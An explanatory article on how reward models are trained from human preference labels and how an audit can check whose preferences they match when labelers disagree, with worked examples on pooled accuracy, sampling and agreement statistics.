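# Whose preferences a reward model audit checks when labelers disagree

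## How a reward model learns from labels and what an audit can claim about it

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score for how good the response is. Developers train it on people's choices between AI responses, then use it to score new responses that no person has read, mostly while training chatbots. The people who make the choices are called labelers (also annotators or raters). An audit of a reward model checks whether its scores match what people prefer. Labelers often want different things from the same prompt, so there is no single standard to match until the auditor specifies whose judgments count and how to combine them.

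### From a choice to a trained chatbot

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's textbook of the same name (2025) divides into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model to answer instructions instead of just continuing text. They then collect people's preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its responses higher. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established this method, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

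A reward model learns from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response a labeler preferred. Labelers often provide more detail, as in the two datasets studied in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In MultiPref, four labelers compared each pair, could declare a tie, and marked their favorite as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five labelers rated each response from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two ratings serves as the preference. Most developers discard the strength of the preference and keep only its direction. When several labelers judged the same pair, developers also commonly take a majority vote, which leaves one label per pair and removes any record of dissent from the training data. They could instead keep each labeler's choice as a separate training example.

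Training then rests on an assumption about how choices arise, the Bradley-Terry model. Under it, the chance that a labeler prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A difference of 0 means an even chance, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 3 means 95%. To fit the rewards, developers minimize a loss that for a single pair is

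$$-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points below. In the second case, training pushes the two scores toward the opposite order. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3.2 on its own doesn't show how much anyone likes the response. The loss also never compares responses to different prompts, so scores for different prompts have no shared zero point. An auditor can therefore test little beyond the order and spacing of responses to the same prompt.

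The formula also has no term for the labeler. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. The labeler's identity is one example, and the labeling instructions can be another. One well-known dataset mixes comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on it has no input indicating which standard applied. The model gives each response a single score across all hidden contexts.

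In the last step the language model generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score is only a proxy for what people want, and hard optimization finds responses that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model and maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

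where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the chatbot in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two models' output probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets the price of that distance. The optimum has a simple form: multiply each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. With a small $\beta$, small differences in reward become large differences in behavior. A cruder method, best-of-N sampling, has the chatbot write N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. There the size of the lead makes no difference at all.

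### Where reward models stand in late 2026

Developers now use reward models alongside automatic checkers, which run code or compare a mathematical answer with a known one. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a run that trains on tasks for both at once and sends each sample to the matching checker or reward model. For chat quality, NVIDIA trained a separate "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data, and then trained the final model to imitate it and other specialized teachers. The reward model there is generative, meaning it is a language model that writes an assessment before it scores. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also uses a generative reward model, which reasons through the strengths of two responses, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them.

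Some developers collect no labels of their own. *Rufus-Air* (2026) takes its rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model, and uses a public preference dataset only for its prompts. Anyone auditing the resulting chatbot has to trace its standard back to labelers its developer never hired. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces conventional scalar reward models with a generative one guided by written rubrics, using only a small set of human annotations. This gives labelers less influence over the standard and gives whoever wrote the rubrics more. An auditor can still check whose preferences the scores match, because a generative reward model also ranks one response above another, and the auditor can compare that ranking with people's choices.

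### Three claims an audit might make

The most modest claim an audit can make is that the reward model predicts the labels in its dataset. To support it, the auditor sets some preference pairs aside before training and counts how often the model gives the higher score to the response the labeler chose. If the test set keeps every individual label, the result is pooled accuracy, the share of all test labels the model predicts correctly, regardless of who gave them. Calculating it requires no information about the labelers. The claim applies only to the dataset, with its particular prompts, instructions and answer buttons. The figure means little unless the auditor says whether the test labels were individual or merged.

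A stronger claim is that the model predicts what the labelers prefer. A label records one choice on one occasion, and the labeler may not have a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which respondents answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from the wording. They tested two preference datasets for this problem. Removing the labelers who judged most inconsistently reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Their argument concerns value-laden judgments. They accept that a choice between a clearly better and a clearly worse response probably reflects a stable preference, so these figures should not be applied to tasks such as coding help.

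For this claim the auditor needs identifiers that link each labeler's choices, and some items that the same labeler judges twice, in different sessions, wordings and orders. New choices by the same people on new prompts would also help. Repeated items don't show whether labelers disagree about what the question means. One labeler may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive, and both will answer consistently. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, detecting this kind of disagreement takes other tools, such as asking labelers how they understood the criteria.

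Readers of an audit usually care whether the reward model represents the users. Labelers may differ from users in income, language, expertise or politics, so the auditor needs to know who the users are and needs either labels from a sample of them or weights that make the labelers resemble them. Even then, the model can serve some users badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its own customers' feedback. Most of the customers come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The trained chatbot mentions the grant less, which helps most users slightly and badly hurts the students who depended on it. The labelers here are the users, and the reward model may predict their preferences very well, but the company still needs a defensible rule for cases where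 users want opposite things, and measuring the model's accuracy can't provide one.

### A 60/40 example

Suppose that 60% of labelers belong to group A and 40% to group B, that every labeler judges every pair, and that members of the same group always choose the same response. The groups agree on 70% of pairs and choose opposite responses on the other 30%, the contested pairs. The 30% figure is plausible, since Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in more than 30% of examples across their two datasets.

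Now take a reward model that always gives the higher score to group A's choice. It predicts every label from group A and 70% of the labels from group B. These two figures are the group agreement rates, and the 30 points between them are the agreement gap. Pooled accuracy weights the two rates by the number of labels:

$$0.6 \times 100\% + 0.4 \times 70\% = 88\%$$

A model that always followed group B would score 82%. No reward model with one score per response can beat 88% on these labels, because it must rank one response first in each contested pair and can at best match the 60% majority. A developer who selects models by pooled accuracy will therefore choose a model that follows the majority, and may well attribute the missing 12% to careless labelers.

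Merging labels hides the conflict further and can raise the score from 88% to as much as 100%, even though the labelers and the reward model stay the same. If all labelers vote on each pair, group A wins every contested vote and the model scores 100%. With random panels of three, group A's choice wins about 65% of the contested votes, and the model scores 89%. If the dataset's makers also drop every pair on which a panel of three was not unanimous, the model scores almost 98%. The published version of HelpSteer2 applies this general kind of filtering, leaving out samples with high disagreement.

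Training on individual labels does leave a trace of the conflict in the size of the reward difference. Let $d$ be the reward of group A's choice minus the reward of group B's choice on one contested pair. Averaged over all labelers, the loss is

$$L(d) = -0.6 \ln \sigma(d) - 0.4 \ln\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big)$$

On the contested pairs, the loss has slope $\sigma(d) - 0.6$, where $d$ is the difference between the two scores, so it is lowest when $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, or $d = \ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. On the uncontested pairs, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, until training ends or a penalty on large scores stops it. This calculation assumes that training can set each pair's difference freely. In practice, each response has a single score that is used in many comparisons, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the resulting order then follows a voting rule, the Borda count.

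Optimization can turn a small reward difference of 0.41 into a strong preference. If a chatbot initially gives the two responses equally often, the optimum with $\beta = 1$ reproduces the 60/40 split. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and the chatbot gives group A's response 98% of the time. Best-of-two sampling picks group A's response whenever the two samples include both responses.

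The 0.41 could also come from a population without factions, which is a problem for an auditor. Suppose everyone agrees on the same 70% of pairs and leans slightly toward the same response on the remaining 30%, so that each labeler picks it 60% of the time. The label shares are identical to those in the population with factions, so the loss and the fitted rewards are too. Pooled accuracy is again $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.6$, or 88%.

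| | Two groups in conflict | One shared weak preference |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled accuracy | 88% | 88% |
| Fitted reward difference, contested pair | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Two random labelers agree on a contested pair | 52% | 52% |
| Group A agreement rate | 100% | 88% |
| Group B agreement rate | 70% | 88% |
| One labeler repeats the same choice on a contested pair | 100% | 52% |

In the population with one weak preference, a chatbot that always gives the favored response gives everyone the response they slightly prefer. In the population with two conflicting groups, there are three prompts in ten where the same chatbot gives 40% of people the response they reject.

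Collecting more anonymous labels does not help an auditor tell the two populations apart. In both, labels on a contested pair from randomly drawn labelers are independent draws with the same 60/40 odds. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) treats the problem in general and adds the possibility that some labelers have no preference. If 20% of labelers firmly favor one response and the other 80% consider it a tie but must choose, and so choose at random, the expected split is again 60/40. The paper concludes that anonymous two-way choices cannot in general show whether disagreement is noise to average away or a lasting difference to preserve. Pooled accuracy summarizes those same choices in one percentage, so it cannot distinguish noise in one shared preference from conflict between two. The populations differ only in the last three rows of the table, and to fill those in, an auditor has to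 know which labels came from the same person or group.

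## Choosing whose judgments count as the standard

Before comparing groups, an auditor has to decide which people to include in the test and in what proportions. These people are the reference population, and the auditor cannot choose them by measurement.

### Five possible reference populations

Whose judgments should count depends partly on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for labelers. They may extend the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide, supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes, or hold some authority over the outcome because they represent the wider population. In the first role, the developer can overrule any label it dislikes, but in the third it has a reason to accept labels even when it disagrees. Coyne finds that developers rarely say which role they have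 in mind.

The easiest reference population to use is the labelers the developer hired, since their labels already exist. Testing against them is useful for checking whether training worked, but the hiring process may have selected for the developer's own views. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) documents that OpenAI screened InstructGPT's labelers largely by how well their rankings and their flags on sensitive content agreed with those of its researchers. A reward model that matches those labelers therefore partly matches OpenAI's researchers. This is no flaw if the labelers' job was to extend the researchers' judgment, but it is little evidence that the model matches anyone else's.

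Current users are affected by the chatbot's answers, and a developer can collect their choices inside the product. However, the data leave out people who quit because they found the chatbot useless in their language, so a company can raise its agreement with users by losing the ones it serves badly. Heavy users also supply more choices than light users, so an auditor who counts every choice equally gives them more weight.

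A random sample of a country's adults avoids self-selection and has the best claim to authority in Coyne's sense. Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone labeler has any authority, but argues that a randomly chosen, representative group could have some, probably only if the developer consents. But many people in such a sample have little experience with chatbots and may form their opinions during the task. If the product is sold worldwide, someone also has to justify using this country's public rather than another's.

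Some people affected by a chatbot's outputs never use it, such as patients whose doctor asks it about a dose, or members of a minority it jokes about. They may know more than anyone about the harm. But the auditor has no list of them to sample from, and they change from prompt to prompt, so the auditor has to decide who counts as affected.

Experts applying written rules are a more natural choice than a poll of the public for some questions, such as the correct dose of a drug. Written rules also make labels easier to reproduce and check. But agreement among the experts shows only that they read the rules the same way, not that anyone else would accept those rules. On questions such as how a chatbot should discuss abortion, it's also unclear what would make someone an expert.

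Coyne mainly recommends splitting labeling into separate dimensions and giving labelers the role that suits each one. An auditor could then use experts for factual accuracy and a representative sample for offensiveness. The wording of the question also has to fit the role. Asking "Which best fits company policy?" has labelers stand in for the developer, while asking whether the system should be able to produce an output at all lets them decide for themselves. Splitting the dimensions seems right where possible, but many preference datasets record only one overall choice per pair. With such data, an auditor can still report agreement with two or three populations and explain why the headline figure uses one of them.

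### How a narrow sample raises the score

In the 60/40 example, groups A and B disagreed on 30% of pairs, and the reward model always followed group A. Let $b$ be group B's share of the test labels and $c$ the share of contested pairs. The model gets only B's labels on contested pairs wrong, so

$$\text{pooled accuracy} = 1 - b\,c$$

With $b = 0.4$ and $c = 0.3$, pooled accuracy is 88%. If group B supplies only 10% of the labels, pooled accuracy rises to 97%, even though the reward model is the same and still agrees with group B 70% of the time. If the developer hires nobody from group B, pooled accuracy is 100%.

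The mix of people can also change which of two reward models looks better:

| Share of labels (A/B) | Model that follows A | Model that follows B |
|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 97% | 73% |
| 60/40 | 88% | 82% |
| 40/60 | 82% | 88% |

If a developer hires 90% of its labelers from group A but 60% of its users are from group B, it will pick the worse model for its users and report a score of 97%.

Survey researchers have long dealt with the same problem. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank compare building a preference dataset to conducting a survey and recommend the same precautions: defining the target population, recruiting to quotas, and recording enough about each labeler to correct imbalances later. The usual correction is post-stratification, which weights each group's answers by its population share divided by its sample share. If groups A and B make up 60% and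 40% of the population but 90% and 10% of the labelers, each label from group B gets a weight of $0.4/0.1 = 4$ and each label from group A a weight of $0.6/0.9 \approx 0.67$. Weighted accuracy is then 88%, which is the correct figure.

Weighting has a cost in precision. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted people that a weighted sample is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

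For 900 labelers from group A and 100 from group B, this comes to $1000^2/2000 = 500$, so weighting halves the effective sample size. Weighting also assumes that the 100 people from group B resemble the rest of the group, which is doubtful if, for example, group B is people over 65 and the 100 are those who do paid tasks online.

Weighting the test labels also does not change the reward model. A model trained on unweighted 90/10 labels learns a reward difference of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ on a contested pair, compared with 0.41 for 60/40 labels. A chatbot trained on its scores will therefore favor group A's choice more strongly than it would if the labels were 60/40.

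### The choice of people changes which chatbot wins

The best-known attempt to recruit labelers more broadly is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected in late 2023. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, through the online research platform Prolific. Participants described their backgrounds and their views on how AI should behave, then chose topics to discuss with chatbots. The researchers asked each participant for two conversations on anything, two on something tied to their values, and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, before continuing with the highest-rated model. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models and links every rating to the participant's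 profile.

Kirk and colleagues recruited UK and US samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, but the match was imperfect and they corrected only part of the skew. Elsewhere, they set quotas to give each world region similar representation. PRISM as a whole still leans White, Western and educated, so although it spans 75 countries, it isn't a representative sample of the world's population.

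Rankings of the 21 models varied with who took part and what they discussed. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Zephyr, a small open model, did very well in conversations on controversial topics but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Some of the regional differences may be due to chance, because Kirk and colleagues also found that random samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings, with only small differences among the top ten models.

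Their most useful experiment for an auditor tests what happens when one set of people chooses a model for another. The researchers put a small group "in the seat of power", took the model that group rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited various populations. Some groups were 10 to 100 people drawn at random from the census-matched sample, and others were 100 men, 100 White people or 100 people aged 45 or over. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that served the population worse. In the US sample, letting only men choose also gave worse results for the population than letting everyone choose.

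Groups of 100 White people appeared to make better choices for the US population as a whole than representative groups of 100 did, but non-White people fared worse under those choices. An auditor who looked only at the population average would have concluded that the all-White groups were better than the representative ones.

In the US sample, no model had more than a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite when shown beside three others. Random picking would give 25%, so the most popular model was well liked, but most participants still rated another answer higher.

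*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a larger and newer study, finds the clearest differences between age groups. In it, 23,404 people in the US and UK talked to two anonymous chatbots at once and then compared them. The study covered 28 models and weighted the results to census data. Its authors work for Prolific, which also supplied the participants. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best, but Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34. Magistral Medium was fifth among Americans aged 55 and over, and tenth in that age group in the UK. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

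Ranks can exaggerate small differences, and Petrova and colleagues say that many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Participants also picked their own topics, so part of the age difference may reflect what they talked about. The change in the top-ranked model is harder to dismiss. A developer testing only on young Americans would have chosen a different model than a developer testing only on older Americans.

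Both studies rank chatbots, but the same comparisons can test a reward model, and several audits have used PRISM in this way.

### Why the responses need sampling too

An auditor can recruit a representative sample of people and still find no disagreement because the responses they compare are too similar. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of someone who tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss". Some users would like an answer that affirms their faith, and others would like a secular one. If every candidate response is secular, religious and secular labelers can only compare them on things like warmth or length, and they may well agree.

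To find out how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, with nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60, with four responses to each. The researchers chose three of the responses by hand, two at opposite ends of a value dimension and one balanced between them. The fourth was a default answer from a Llama model. The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. In all five countries, people's choices varied widely on both dimensions.

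The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 leading language models and had an AI judge classify the answers. In English, nearly all of the models' average scores fell in the secular, self-expressive quarter of the chart, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model answered a prompt four times, on average at least one answer was traditional only 15% of the time, and at least one was survival-oriented 30% of the time. Raising the models' randomness setting didn't reliably help, because it varies the words more than the values.

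Similar responses lower $c$, the groups' disagreement rate, in the formula $1 - bc$. Suppose the groups would disagree on 30% of pairs if the responses covered the range of things people want, but they disagree on only 5% of the pairs actually sampled. With the labelers split 60/40, pooled accuracy is 98%. A narrow sample of people inflates accuracy by about the same amount, but that problem is easier to detect. With too few labelers from group B, the audit can still report group B's agreement rate of 70%. When the responses are too similar, that rate rises to 95% and the agreement gap shrinks to 5 points, so even a careful breakdown by group looks reassuring. Weighting can't fix this, because nobody made the comparisons that would have shown the conflict.

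PRISM has this problem despite its varied participants. Zhang, Milli and colleagues kept its opening prompts, used an AI judge to pick whichever response better fitted a given value, such as traditional values, and trained models on these choices. Models trained on choices among PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 different models, had win rates close to chance against untrained ones. The researchers then asked a single model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" to each prompt, and models trained on choices among these won about 70% to 90% of the time. A difference in labelers can't explain the result, because the same judge supplied the labels in every condition. PRISM's later turns are probably even less informative, since Kirk and colleagues note that both responses then came from the same model and participants gave them closer scores.

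The researchers used this method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment. The current version has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. These people came from a labeling platform, not the YouGov survey, so the survey's claim to be nationally representative doesn't apply to them. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of the prompts, so an auditor can see directly which responses divide people. PRISM can't show this in the same way, because its participants mostly wrote their own prompts.

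Deliberately varied responses can make conflict look more common than it is for users of the current chatbot. An auditor making a claim about today's product should therefore use responses the product actually gives. The varied set is a better test of whether the reward model represents people's preferences, because training can push the chatbot toward responses it now rarely produces. The different rankings for controversial and unguided conversations in PRISM suggest that the choice of prompts raises the same issue.

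### What developers disclose about their labelers

Outside auditors of a commercial reward model usually won't know who the original labelers were. Chalkidis searched the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and the best information there dates from 2022. InstructGPT had about 40 labelers, of whom 53% were based in Southeast Asia and 17% in the US. Three quarters were under 35, and 90% had a university degree. The labelers for Anthropic's 2022 preference dataset were all in the US, 68% of them White and more than 70% with a degree. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not filter its workers by agreement.

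Later documents contain almost nothing comparable. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but did not report how many labelers it used or their demographics. OpenAI gave no further details for GPT-4 or its successors. Chalkidis suggests several reasons, including commercial secrecy and a shift toward AI-generated data.

A broader measure shows a similar pattern. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, some of which cover the sources of new human-written data and the instructions given to the people who write it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the most opaque areas. The 2025 index made several indicators stricter and added new companies, so the drop overstates the decline in disclosure. Still, some companies had stopped publishing information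 they used to publish. IBM scored 95, which suggests that other companies could disclose much more if they wanted to.

An outside auditor who doesn't know the labelers' backgrounds can't weight the developer's labels to match any population. With access to the reward model's scores, the auditor can instead collect new labels from a chosen population and compare them with those scores. This can show that the model serves some group badly, but it may not show whether the developer hired too few people from that group or lost their views later, for example by merging labels.

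### When a model applies written rules

Increasingly, there are no human labelers whose preferences an audit could check. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model follows written principles to generate training data that people would otherwise have supplied. Chalkidis notes that Meta and Alibaba both say most of their training data is now model-generated. DeepSeek-V4's rubric-guided reward model is a more recent step away from human labeling.

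A single AI labeler usually gives each pair one verdict, so the dataset has no contested pairs and a reward model can score close to 100% on it. That score measures how well the reward model copies the AI labeler. The auditor still has to check whether the AI labeler applies the rules as their authors intended, and whether the people in the reference population would accept the results. Experts can help with the first question, but the second requires asking the population. Chalkidis found that developers most likely chose the objectives in all six model families, though this is undocumented for half of them.

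Chalkidis describes one attempt to involve the public, a 2024 experiment run in collaboration with Anthropic. It trained one model on principles gathered from about 1,000 US adults and another on Anthropic's own principles. The model trained on the public's principles was less socially biased on many dimensions.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) took a different approach. OpenAI's published Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US, all of whom could read English. Without reading the Spec, each person ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably differ, and explained the rankings. OpenAI generated three of the four responses to cover different opinions, which avoids some of the sameness found in PRISM. A reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker,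 then ranked the same responses by applying the Spec.

On average, participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and objectivity, while disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI proposed changes based on these disagreements, adopted some, and deferred or rejected others after an internal review. The review considered risks that individual rankings don't capture, such as the possibility that a more permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about public opinion, while OpenAI kept the authority to decide on changes.

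The 80% figure comes from a comparison with one model's reading of the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that another model might read it differently. OpenAI also says that earlier training on human preference data probably influenced the ranker. The preferences of earlier, undescribed labelers may therefore affect even a system that is supposed to follow only written rules.

The main weakness for an audit concerned with disagreement is that OpenAI looked for preferences that participants shared and left their differences to future research. An average of 80% could mean that the Spec suits everyone fairly well, or that it suits most people very well and a minority badly. OpenAI has published the dataset, so other researchers can look for such a minority.

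## Finding out why labelers disagree

Participants in OpenAI's study disagreed with the Model Spec Ranker about 20% of the time. Some disagreement may come from a minority with different values, but a participant may also have overlooked a mistake in a response, chosen almost at random between two good ones, or understood the prompt differently. An auditor who counts all these cases as conflict over values will greatly overstate it, so the auditor has to find out why people disagreed before comparing groups.

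### What agreement statistics leave out

The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which measures how much more often two labelers agree than they would by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the labelers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each labeler gave each answer at their usual rate without looking at the items. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

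In the 60/40 example, two random labelers agree on every uncontested pair and on 52% of the contested ones, or 85.6% overall. With the responses in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.71. The population with one shared weak preference has the same kappa, because kappa doesn't measure whether a person would answer the same way again. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), which is about educational data, lists noise, an ambiguous concept and real differences between raters as possible sources of low agreement. It adds that labelers can agree perfectly because they share a bias.

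Kappa also depends heavily on how common each answer is. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use remembered preferences, two people checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0 because, with one person accepting everything, the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%. Randomly ordering the two responses in each preference pair mostly prevents this problem. An audit that asks whether single responses are harmful can easily run into it, since most responses are harmless.

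### What labelers disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read the pairs. They called a pair diverging if labelers preferred different responses and at least one had a strong preference. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had a labeler who considered it significantly better.

Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. This statistic penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so two strong preferences in opposite directions count far more than a slight preference paired with a tie. Both values are "fair" on a widely used scale from 1977. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement statistics, cites criticism that such fixed cutoffs are too rigid for subjective tasks. Labelers compared responses directly for one dataset and rated them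 separately for the other, so the gap between the two kappas is weak evidence of which labelers were more careful.

The researchers drew up a list of causes from 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then independently classified 50 new pairs per dataset and agreed with each other moderately well (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58).

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
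|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

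A pair can have several causes of disagreement, so each column adds up to about 160%. Length is the most common cause in both datasets. For example, one prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses are 356 and 53 words long. One unclear task is a request to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). One response describes such a server, while the other starts acting as one. The datasets probably differ in refusals because MultiPref includes some prompts from a dataset about harmful requests.

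Few of these causes look like conflicts of values. Disputes over safety refusals may involve them, but most of the other causes concern style or clarity, perhaps partly because the responses were too similar to bring out deeper conflicts.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from labelers' errors, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. They assigned the causes by reading the pairs, without asking the labelers again, and their list has no category for labeler error. The category "mistakes in a response" covers faults in what the AI wrote. When two responses differ in length, a reader can name length as the cause even if one labeler clicked the wrong button. Counting how often responses differ in length on pairs where labelers agreed would give a baseline.

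Occasional slips could also produce a lot of disagreement. Suppose that there are no group differences and every labeler picks the same, better response 90% of the time. Four labelers will then split on

$$1 - 0.9^4 - 0.1^4 \approx 34\%$$

of pairs, which isn't far from MultiPref's 39%. The comparison is rough, since MultiPref labelers could also declare ties and the 39% leaves out splits between slight preferences. Still, the rate of disagreement alone can't show that labelers held firm and opposite preferences. Someone has to ask them again.

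### Asking the same person twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for PRISM participants who contradicted themselves. Some had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once, and the researchers found 44 cases in which two such ratings differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave both 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

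The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real opinion to report. They attributed 14 to opinions formed on the spot and 4 to confusion about the task, and considered one a genuine but unsettled opinion. These proportions deserve little weight because the sample is small and the classification rests on the researchers' reading of the content. The sample also can't show how common inconsistency is, since it contains only inconsistent ratings. The researchers counted all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. But PRISM participants rated opening answers alongside those of other models, so a plain greeting may get a lower score next to a warmer one.

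To study rewording, Ghafouri and colleagues used the dataset from *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One participant gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

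A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some of those decisions are debatable. In a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, one prompt asks for "detailed steps" while the other specifies that the weaknesses would not be exploited. The rate of strong inconsistency was 22% for the app pair and 24% for the reactor pair, but only 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. The average ratings of the two reactor prompts also differed by 15 points, so participants may have noticed a difference in meaning that the researcher missed.

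Both tests use ratings, but auditing a reward model mainly requires information about choices. Someone whose slider ratings vary may still prefer the same response every time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own earlier questions, then repeated the comparisons three days later without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Even when they had first called one response much better, they preferred it again only 74% of the time, compared with 59% when they had called it slightly better. In the remaining comparisons, some may have changed their answer to "about the same" rather than to the other response, and ten people are too few for a precise estimate.

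Repeated choices can separate the two populations that looked identical in the 60/40 example. On a set of contested pairs, let $R$ be the chance that one labeler makes the same choice twice, and $M$ the chance that two different labelers make the same choice. If a labeler's two answers are independent apart from that person's own leaning, then

$$S = \frac{R - M}{1 - M}$$

is the share of the variation in choices that comes from lasting differences between people. The formula has the same form as kappa, with agreement between people in place of chance agreement. In the 60/40 example, $M$ is 52%. If $R$ is also 52%, then $S$ is 0 and people differ from each other no more than they differ from themselves. If $R$ is 100%, $S$ is 1 and all the disagreement is lasting. An $R$ of 80% gives 0.58. People who remember their first answer and repeat it for the sake of consistency will push $S$ up, so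 the second session should come days later and show the responses in the opposite order.

### Whether validity comes before aggregation

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that, logically, one must ask whether answers are preferences at all before asking how to combine them. This seems right for a single contested pair, because if labelers would switch sides tomorrow, the result of a vote depends on the day their answers are collected. The researchers also accept that unstable answers can contain information, since someone who picks the same response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn.

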